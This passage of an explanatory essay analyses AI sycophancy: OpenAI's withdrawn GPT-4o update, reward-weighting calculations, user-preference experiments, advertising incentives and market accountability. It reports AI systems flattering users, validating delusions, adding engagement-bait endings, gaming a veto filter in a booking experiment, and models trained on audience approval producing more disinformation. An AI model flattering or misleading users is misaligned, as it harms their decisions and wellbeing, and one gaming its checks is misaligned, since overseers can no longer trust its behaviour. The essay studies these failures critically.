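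Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner, then tried HH and thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and too extravagant in its praise of users. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. In both accounts, the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the model because users in the A/B test had liked it.

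OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided the update was a failure. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began to restore the previous version, GG, which took about a day.

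In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, in a more detailed "early assessment", it said that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to tip the model towards sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably made the shift larger. It had seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that they did so generally.

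Such a combination is plausible. OpenAI says it often tests small adjustments to training one at a time and then merges them. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer a lead of 0.4 over a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. With β = 0.05 and equal starting probabilities, flattering answers make up 0.7% of the total after one change, which a tester could easily miss. Their share rises to 12% with two changes and 73% with all three.

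That makes OpenAI's account coherent but doesn't confirm it. The company states as fact that it added the thumbs reward, that the A/B test was favourable and that the finished model was noticeably more sycophantic, but how much the thumbs reward contributed remains uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. They don't describe how the teams established this.

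Two details suggest that the thumbs reward wasn't the whole cause. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would include GG, the version OpenAI went back to. And OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, while the later one calls them an additional reward in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. OpenAI could separate the causes by retraining HH without the thumbs reward and changing nothing else, but neither statement reports such a comparison.

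OpenAI later told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. In December 2025, under pressure from Google, Altman nevertheless asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

### When other rewards keep approval in check

In the candle example, the main reward limits flattery at low weights because it scores the candid answer clearly higher. It offers much less protection if the people who supply it share users' taste for agreement. If paid annotators supply the main reward and like flattery enough to give it 0.9 instead of 0.6, the share of flattering answers at a weight of 0.3 on users' approval is 83% instead of 7%. A weight that is safe for one kind of question may therefore be unsafe for another. The main reward is likely to limit flattery well when a program can check the answer, as when code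 passes or fails its tests, but no such test exists for advice about a marriage.

A reward can also restrain only the answers it scores. Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward did not penalise unnecessary goodbyes on the prompts where the model earned hearts, which may be one reason the goodbyes spread. They suggest maximising hearts only among answers that are already very helpful, instead of trading one reward against the other. In the candle example, a simple version would require the main reward to average at least 0.9. This would cap the flattering share at 25%, however heavily the developer weighted users' approval.

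Such a limit doesn't weaken as the weight on approval rises, but it works only for faults that the main reward can detect. The veto in the booking experiment was also a fixed limit, and the model avoided it by behaving badly in a way the filter missed.

A model is more likely to exploit flaws in its reward model as training moves its answers further from those the reward model was trained on. Nie and colleagues describe a failed version of Meta's social chatbots, V12. A reward model based on users' conversations scored V12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, more than for any successful version. A reward model based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of users hardly changed, but they engaged 2.9% less. V12 also used far more emojis. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models' results as a warning and tries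 to keep a new version's win rate below 65%.

This precaution is useful to any developer, but Meta adopted it to protect engagement. It would not detect flattery that both reward models scored highly. For the same chatbots, the team used predictions of users' behaviour only to help select examples for the model to imitate, because it found the signals noisy. It describes their use in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

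A developer that weights its reward signals carefully in training can still release a sycophantic model if it chooses the release version by user approval. Releasing whichever of several versions users like best is close to best-of-N selection, with whole models in place of single answers. If the versions are equally useful and users enjoy flattery, the winner will tend to be the most flattering. Testing every version for sycophancy before the A/B test would let the developer remove the worst ones. Anthropic developed such a test in 2022, and OpenAI began adding its own to its launch process after it withdrew HH.

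## Whether users want flattery

The case against training on users' approval assumes that users like flattery enough to reward it, but surveys suggest that they want truthfulness instead. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. But people may not choose what they say they want, so researchers have run experiments in which people talk to chatbots that differ in how readily they agree.

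### Quarrels and personal advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that users prefer sycophancy. The researchers ran two experiments with 1,604 people in the United States, and registered their plans beforehand so they could not choose their analysis after seeing the results.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined being in a quarrel that someone had described on a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply, which took the poster's side, or a rewritten reply that took the readers' side. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other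 to treat them as the opposite.

| Average rating, approving version compared with disapproving version | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

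The 25% increase is about one point on a seven-point scale. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science* under the same title, bringing the total to 2,405 people. They told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI. People thought less of the reply when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

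These experiments compare approval with condemnation, and someone who dislikes hearing that everything she did was unacceptable may not want flattery either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. No one knew who was right in the real conflicts, so people who felt more in the right were not necessarily mistaken, and a chatbot that condemns every user will be unfair to some of them.

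*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral version and a challenging one. The neutral version presented several points of view, and a second pass through the model removed any validating language. The challenging version questioned the user's views. In one experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, without labels and in random order, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance.

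People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective. After trying the alternatives, most participants preferred sycophancy, apparently more because they felt understood than because of the advice, and 45% preferred something else.

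In a longer experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned some participants to have 12 conversations with one of these versions over three weeks, and others to use no chatbot. The topics included unwise choices, such as neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood and rated the conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and their emotional wellbeing was no better.

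A further experiment with 1,099 people compared the sycophantic and neutral versions after one conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite. This is only a plausible reading, though, because the two teams asked different questions.

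Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that brief conversations about politics with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The topics included gun rights and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Rathje and colleagues attributed the change in attitudes to one-sided facts, but people's enjoyment to validation.

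### Economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached more reassuring conclusions. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each person ten tasks from a set of 30 that social scientists often study. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and an investment fund, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. A typical task had four steps:

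1. The participant read the task and said which way she was leaning, for example towards giving the stranger a substantial amount.
2. In about a third of tasks she went straight to her decision. In the rest she first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes, starting with a suggested message that mentioned her leaning.
3. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. It had either a plain prompt, meant to resemble products like ChatGPT, or the same prompt with an added instruction to help her feel confident in her leaning.
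4. She made her decision, usually with real money at stake, and rated any chatbot she had used.

Even the plain version was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

To see whether this distorted decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned one way with people who leaned the other. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. If flattery had led people further in the direction they already favoured, the gap would have widened. Instead, the plain chatbot moved each group about 0.11 standard deviations towards the other:

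change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The conversation closed about a fifth of the gap. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot still raising considerations against the user's leaning, which were the ones she was most likely to have missed. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. In tasks without one, the main evidence that decisions improved is that people felt more certain of them. That evidence is weak because the more sycophantic version of the chatbot increased certainty more, even though it seems to have reduced errors less.

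In the more sycophantic version, 77% of considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap between the groups was about the same as without a chatbot. So flattery did push people towards their leanings, but in the plain version useful information outweighed that effect.

Few researchers expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy itself tends to widen it.

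Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic version. On five-point scales where the average was about 3.5, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the plain one. About 65% of participants overall asked for the same chatbot again, and those who used the sycophantic version were 1.5 percentage points less likely to do so. These differences are tiny. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised usefulness by 0.18 points, more than twice as much as the sycophancy instruction lowered it.

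The researchers also checked whether companies were making their models more sycophantic. They sent 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the plain version in the experiment. Sycophancy rose slightly among models released since 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. At that rate, models would take ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic version.

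This comparison covers only first replies to questions about economic tasks, so a model could become more flattering about people's marriages or novels without affecting the result. A comparison of released models can also miss a short-lived update, such as OpenAI's in April 2025.

### How both sets of results can be right

Cheng and colleagues conclude that users' preferences give developers a perverse incentive to keep AI sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann find little sign that demand will make it more sycophantic. These claims are compatible because the experiments differ in what they compared, what people talked about and what the researchers measured.

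| Experiments | Versions compared | Subject | Effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving or disapproving | Quarrels | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | Personal dilemmas | Choice of chatbot, satisfaction with other people |
| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic or disagreeable | Politics | Extremity and certainty of attitudes |
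| Conlon and Schwardmann | Plain or more sycophantic, with a no-chatbot group | Economic choices | Decisions, errors, certainty |

The two studies compare different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, so their experiment compares ordinary sycophancy with much less of it. Conlon and Schwardmann compare ordinary sycophancy with more of it. Users could easily prefer the ordinary level in both cases.

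The subject of a conversation matters because people are more invested in a quarrel than in a tax calculation. Conlon and Schwardmann say that their results don't rule out harm where someone's identity or ego is involved. Their participants were less keen to consult the chatbot about moral tasks than about others, which suggests that they mainly wanted information from it. Harm can also occur with unemotional subjects. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* as evidence that, in a classic puzzle where people have to discover a rule, using AI may strengthen their tendency to look only for confirmation.

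The measured effects also differ, and neither predicts the other. For example, a user can make a better investment after talking to a chatbot and still be less willing to apologise to her sister.

### Are current models near the preferred level?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the amount of validation users like best. If so, users should prefer them to both less and more sycophantic models.

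Naveed and Fain tested a wider range in a single experiment, using instructions to create four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version put accuracy before agreement, an ordinary version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. They randomly assigned each of 200 people to one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

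Participants were least satisfied with the objective version, giving it 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. They also rated it less respectful than the other three, although it was instructed to be respectful. The ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

On a separate test of how often each version agreed with a user's stated view, the objective version scored 54.8%, the ordinary one 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 89.5%, so the ordinary version is almost exactly in the middle. After adjustment for differences between participants, satisfaction was 0.64 points lower with the objective version than with the ordinary one. It was an estimated 0.12 points lower with the strongly sycophantic version than with the ordinary one, but that difference could be chance. A parabola through these three points peaks at about 78% agreement, where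 satisfaction is only 0.05 points higher than with the ordinary version.

That supports the idea that the ordinary model was close to the preferred level, but three data points are too few to establish the shape of a curve. The mildly sycophantic version, which should be near the peak, scored 0.17 points below the ordinary one, which shows how noisy results are with about 50 people per version. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate agreement from warmth, so the objective version may have scored lower because it was less warm.

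The evidence fits a plateau at least as well as a peak. Users seem to gain nothing from sycophancy beyond the ordinary level, and to object very little to it. If training accidentally makes a model more sycophantic, ratings may therefore not show the problem. In the same study, the strongly sycophantic version's accuracy on a set of factual questions fell to 8.7% under repeated pressure from a user, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Participants who discussed policy with the strongly sycophantic version were about as satisfied as those who had the ordinary one, but they weren't asking it those factual questions, so they may never have seen its worst fault.

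Results from real products are less reassuring. An update that OpenAI later withdrew as too sycophantic had done better than the previous version in the company's A/B test, and Meta's assistant received more hearts from users when training gave hearts more weight. Both new versions also differed from the old ones in other ways, and hearts don't directly measure usefulness. Still, these results suggest that some measures of approval keep rising after ratings of usefulness have levelled off.

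The level of flattery people prefer could also change. People may judge a chatbot against the ones they are used to, so a gradual increase in flattery across the industry could make today's models seem cold. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. Tastes also vary widely around the average, and 45% of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants turned down the sycophantic version.

### The users who missed GPT-4o

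Public reactions to GPT-4o seem to contradict each other. In April 2025, users ridiculed an update to the model for its flattery. In August, users protested when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and said it would shut GPT-4o down. Within days, Sam Altman said that paying customers could keep it.

OpenAI later set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this prompted a second protest. Users complained that the newer GPT-5.2 was not on the same wavelength, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged close relationships with the chatbot. Some tried to recreate GPT-4o on their own computers. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but that only GPT-4o had made the user feel it.

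The two reactions contradict each other less than they seem to. The protesters were asking for the model that remained after OpenAI withdrew the April update, not the update itself. They may also have been different people from those who had laughed at the soggy cereal café. Someone who is annoyed by praise when she asks a technical question may also be grateful for warmth when she is lonely.

OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still using GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. It is tempting to conclude that hardly anyone wanted the model's manner, but the figure understates demand in several ways:

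- After August 2025, OpenAI had promised the model only to paying customers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.
- People often stay with whichever model the product offers by default.
- GPT-4o dated from 2024, so choosing it meant giving up the abilities of newer models.
- OpenAI had given its newer models a "friendly" style and controls for warmth, so some people who liked GPT-4o's manner could get something similar without it.

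Vocal users can show that a preference exists and how strongly some people hold it, but not how common it is, because a forum full of complaints looks much the same whether 100,000 people miss a model or ten million do. The mockery in April has the same weakness. To find out how many users want a warmer chatbot, a company could take a random sample of users, which would include people who never post about chatbots. It could offer them the same up-to-date model in several styles, with no default, and ask them to choose again after a few months.

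Strength of feeling matters in its own right, though. A psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed compared the most attached users' loss of a model to losing a friend. A company that encourages such attachment and then withdraws the model can harm users who are too few to affect its average ratings.

### What this means for whose preferences should count

The result most favourable to consumer sovereignty comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, in which people tried three styles and most picked the one that made them feel understood. That preference is reasonable, and a developer who overrode it would be repeating the mistake of Abba Lerner's teacher, who told him he did not want something after he had said he did. But a large minority chose differently, which is a reason to offer settings instead of training one model on everybody's approval.

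But some users are mistaken about what they are choosing. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased, and some of Cheng and colleagues' described theirs as "objective" and "fair". Bernheim and Rangel's rule allows an analyst to discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding. Under that rule, a developer serving users' considered interests would have grounds to correct these users' preference, but not the preference of users who knowingly wanted sympathy. It might be able to satisfy both groups, since users seem to enjoy the validation, while the distortion seems to come from one-sided facts. A chatbot could tell a tenant that her anger is understandable and also that her lease is against her. Whether users would like that as much as plain agreement remains to be tested.

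A developer that applies its own standards should expect lower ratings for candour, at least until it finds a better way to disagree. It also can't rely on ratings to detect excessive flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot lost most of its ability to correct people's leanings, but its usefulness rating barely fell.

The member of the wider public who matters most here is the other person in the quarrel. When Cheng and colleagues' participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Whether the approving chatbot wronged the other person depends on what the public expects of it. A neutral chatbot may be enough if it only has to avoid making quarrels worse. But if it should also encourage people to apologise when they are at fault, it will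 sometimes have to tell them they are at fault, and users are likely to rate it lower for doing so.

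## Whether market-style accountability reaches developers and their models

A developer that trains on approval might still keep its chatbot honest if flattery lost it customers or money. Restaurants improve under this kind of pressure. A diner can taste that the soup is off, eat elsewhere next time, warn her friends, and claim damages if it makes her ill. These pressures work whether or not the cook cares about her. They also work for some of what chatbots do, but they are much weaker for advice that people can't check.

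| What makes a seller answerable | Restaurant | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers learn about quality | During the meal or soon after | Within minutes for code, perhaps never for a reading of a lease |
| Buyers can leave | The next restaurant is down the road | A rival's app opens in seconds, but it doesn't know the user |
| Buyers talk to one another | They have eaten from the same menu | Each has had different answers, in private |
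| Buyers can claim damages | The diner must show that the soup made her ill | The user must show that an answer caused what she did next |

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. When customers leave, the firm loses money but doesn't learn from their exit what went wrong. It can learn that from complaints, but complaining takes effort, and a firm may ignore people who keep paying. Hirschman also saw that competition can fail to discipline firms that all have the same fault, because each loses some annoyed customers but gains some from its rivals, so no firm's sales fall. This could happen with flattery, since all 54 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison favoured the user's leaning.

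Voice has had some success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in April 2025, complaints from its most vocal users led OpenAI to withdraw the update to GPT-4o that people in its A/B test had preferred. These complaints contained information that ratings lacked. A thumbs down on ChatGPT's praise for the soggy cereal café would have recorded only that somebody disliked the answer, but anyone who read the praise could see what was wrong with it.

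In March 2026 OpenAI updated another model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to use fewer endings such as "You'll never believe…", which tempt the user to send another message. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) describes the change, and its writer had already published instructions for switching the endings off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, OpenAI made its product less moreish, although this may have shortened conversations.

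But people complain only about faults they notice. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a stream of emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. So some of the people ChatGPT was misleading were writing to praise it. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

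The April complaints also led OpenAI to remove only the most obvious flattery. The March version it restored was probably too sycophantic as well, but the company didn't want to go back further and lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Accountability that depends on users leaving can miss the people who are doing worst. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more. In either case, a company that measures success by how often people return would count them among its best customers.

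### What it costs to leave

Trying a second chatbot is easy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that 80% of people who use AI tools have tried ChatGPT, 48% Google's Gemini and 30% Microsoft's Copilot. So at least 28% have tried both ChatGPT and Gemini (80 + 48 − 100). This is weak evidence about switching, because someone who tried Gemini once may never have used it again.

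A user gains from moving to a better chatbot if

g × T > C

where g is how much better it is for her each month, T is how many months she expects to use it, and C is the cost of moving. If a more candid chatbot is worth £1 a month more to her and she expects to use it for two years, she gains by moving as long as it costs her less than £24 in time and trouble.

Memory features raise C. A user has less to explain to a chatbot that remembers her job, her diet and her quarrel with her sister, and she would have to explain it all again to a rival. She benefits from this, but it also allows the company to let quality slip further before long-standing users leave. A rule that let users take their stored memories to a rival would lower C. It would not help with errors users can't see, because a user who doesn't know that another chatbot is more accurate will think g is zero and stay even if C is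 also zero.

In a workplace, the employer usually decides whether to stop using an AI product. Emotional attachment can also keep people from leaving, as it did for some users of GPT-4o. Hirschman thought loyalty could be useful because loyal customers complain before they leave. GPT-4o's admirers did complain, but they wanted its warmth back.

It is also hard for a developer to know why users leave. TechRadar reports that a "cancel GPT" trend began in early 2026 after OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. If subscriptions fell then, OpenAI could not have told from the numbers whether people objected to the contract or to the chatbot's tone.

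### Advertising and free users

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI loses no subscription when one of them leaves. It began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026. By 21 October it was showing them in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. They appear on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, but not on the more expensive plans. OpenAI is also testing agents that businesses sponsor.

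In August, OpenAI said its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. It then had about a billion weekly users, most of them on the free plan, according to Insider.gr's Greek-language report *OpenAI*. At that rate, advertising brings in roughly $1 per user per year, compared with $96 from a Go subscriber. The comparison is crude, since advertisements were running in only about 40 countries and free users may subscribe later. Still, losing one free user costs OpenAI very little, and only a large number of departures would noticeably reduce its revenue.

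In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that advertisements will not influence answers, that advertisers will not see conversations, and that the company does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches advertisements to the topic of a conversation and to the user's past chats and interactions with advertisements, but keeps advertisements away from health, mental health and politics. Free users can opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer messages a day.

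These promises would prevent the crudest conflict of interest, in which a recipe includes a brand of hot sauce because its maker has paid. A subtler one remains, because OpenAI has more places to show advertisements, and so earns more, when people come back more often, even if no advertisement changes an answer. The promise about time spent doesn't cover return visits, and an OpenAI spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at them as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Subscriptions already reward return visits, since people cancel what they don't use, and advertising extends that incentive to users who pay nothing.

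OpenAI defends advertising by saying it pays for free access, which matters to people who can't afford a subscription. It also reported in March 2026 that the test had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but did not define those metrics. Trust would be a poor check anyway if users can't tell when an answer has changed.

Advertisers are in a better position than users to hold OpenAI to account. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* lists outside firms that will measure whether ads lead to sales, pilots in which other firms check where ads appear, and a tool for keeping ads away from chosen phrases. An advertiser who dislikes the results can move its budget. Users have no similar outside measure of whether the advice they receive is good.

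Competition works better on features that people can see. Anthropic mocked ChatGPT's advertisements in its first Super Bowl campaign, and users who object to advertisements can easily tell which products have them.

### Two models of the market for news

Economists have studied a similar problem in newspapers, whose readers often can't check what they read. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that a source may slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs even if the readers want only the truth. People who don't know how good a source is will think better of it when it agrees with them.

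In a chatbot version of this argument, a tenant is 70% sure that her landlord has to repaint. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 80% of the time), and she expects either kind to report what it finds.

1. An excellent chatbot would agree with her 70% of the time and an ordinary one 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2).
2. If the answer agrees with her, the probability that the chatbot is excellent rises from 50% to 53%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 44%.
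3. Suppose that the chatbot is ordinary and its evidence goes against her. If she never learns the truth, it gets a better reputation by agreeing.
4. If she always learns the truth, a correct answer raises the probability to 56% and a wrong one reduces it to zero. The evidence against her is right 63% of the time, given that she started at 70%. Disagreeing therefore leaves an average of 35%, and agreeing leaves 20%.

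With these numbers, honesty is better for the chatbot's reputation if the truth comes out more than about 38% of the time. Competition can help too, because one source may expose another's mistake.

Sendhil Mullainathan (later one of Kleinberg's co-authors) and Andrei Shleifer reached a less hopeful result in *The Market for News* (2005), because they assumed that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. In their model, the report that readers like best is

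report = evidence + φ/(φ + χ) × (belief − evidence)

where φ is how much readers value agreement and χ is how much they dislike slant. If a woman believes that her candle business has an 80% chance of surviving, the evidence suggests 20%, and she cares equally about both, she will be happiest with a report that says 50%. When readers share a belief, competition lowers the price of newspapers but leaves the slant unchanged. When readers disagree, rival papers move to opposite sides and slant more than a single paper that serves everyone. A reader who buys both can still work out roughly what happened.

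Comparing several sources is a weaker safeguard with chatbots than with newspapers. Two newspapers may slant in opposite directions, but two chatbots asked the same question by the same user may both lean towards her. A user in a dispute with her sister would probably learn more by asking one chatbot to consider her sister's side than by putting her own side to several.

Neither model is about chatbots, but their conditions suggest where competition should improve answers:

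| Question | Does the user learn the truth? | Does she want a particular answer? | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does this code crash? | Usually, within minutes | No | Better answers |
| Which of these televisions has 8K resolution? | After buying one | Perhaps slightly | Better answers, if she connects the fault with the advice |
| Does my landlord have to repaint? | Only if there is a dispute | Yes | Little pressure for accuracy |
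| Was I right to walk out on my sister? | Perhaps never | Strongly | More answers that take her side |

### A simulated market in which nobody learns the truth

El and Zou tested what happens when models learn to win over an audience that can't check their claims. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task worked in the same way:

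1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article, under instructions to stay truthful.
2. Twenty simulated people with different life stories, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both messages and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model to write more messages like the majority's choice. In a second version, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
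4. The trained model then competed against its untrained self on new examples, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content.

The results with text feedback were:

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
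| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election task and encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often on social media.

El and Zou report the harms mainly as relative increases, which make them look larger. The most striking is a 188.6% increase in disinformation from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40%, or about four more pitches out of 1,024. Llama's social media disinformation fell by 29% with text feedback and by 15% without it.

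The paper's summary also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products 5.7% more often than before training. The 14.0% rise came from the version with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points.

The researchers repeated the work with an audience described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19% and 18%. Disinformation didn't change on average in the election task, and it fell in three of four cases on social media. The effect therefore seems fairly robust for exaggeration and weaker for outright falsehood.

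In a test with real people, Llama's trained pitches won 520 of 925 comparisons, so they appealed to humans as well as to simulated shoppers. But the test doesn't show whether people would keep buying from a seller who had told them a watch case was silicone without knowing what it was made of.

The simulated shoppers never received a product, returned one or warned a friend. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may punish fabrications. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how a model can change when it is rewarded for winning people over and nobody learns the truth, but weaker evidence about markets in which customers do find out. It also didn't test how rival companies respond to each other, because every contest was between versions of the same model.

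### Competitive pressure at OpenAI

OpenAI's records of what it wanted to increase are more direct evidence about a company. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial among colleagues used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described ChatGPT as competing even with human interaction.

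In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusions more, so the company was willing to give up some of what people liked. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

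On 2 December Altman declared a "code red". He postponed advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for health and shopping so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026). In his memo he asked for better use of user signals and said that OpenAI should top rankings such as LM Arena. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, takes this to mean that the company was choosing user feedback over professional judgement, even at the risk of more sycophancy. The words he quotes don't establish that, because a company can use signals from users to find slow or confusing answers without training its model to please them.

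This record shows that competition influenced what OpenAI's managers asked for. It doesn't show that the October goal or the December memo made ChatGPT more flattering, and some of the pressure may have helped users. Putting off advertising to improve the product is what a defender of markets would expect a company with strong rivals to do. The trouble with a target of 5% more daily users is that staff can reach it with either faster answers or more tempting ones.

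The complaints of April 2025 countered the pressure to increase daily users, and they worked within days, but they depended on a failure so absurd that thousands of people noticed it at once. A target for daily users affects decisions every week, including small changes that nobody outside the company would notice.

### Is the model a seller?

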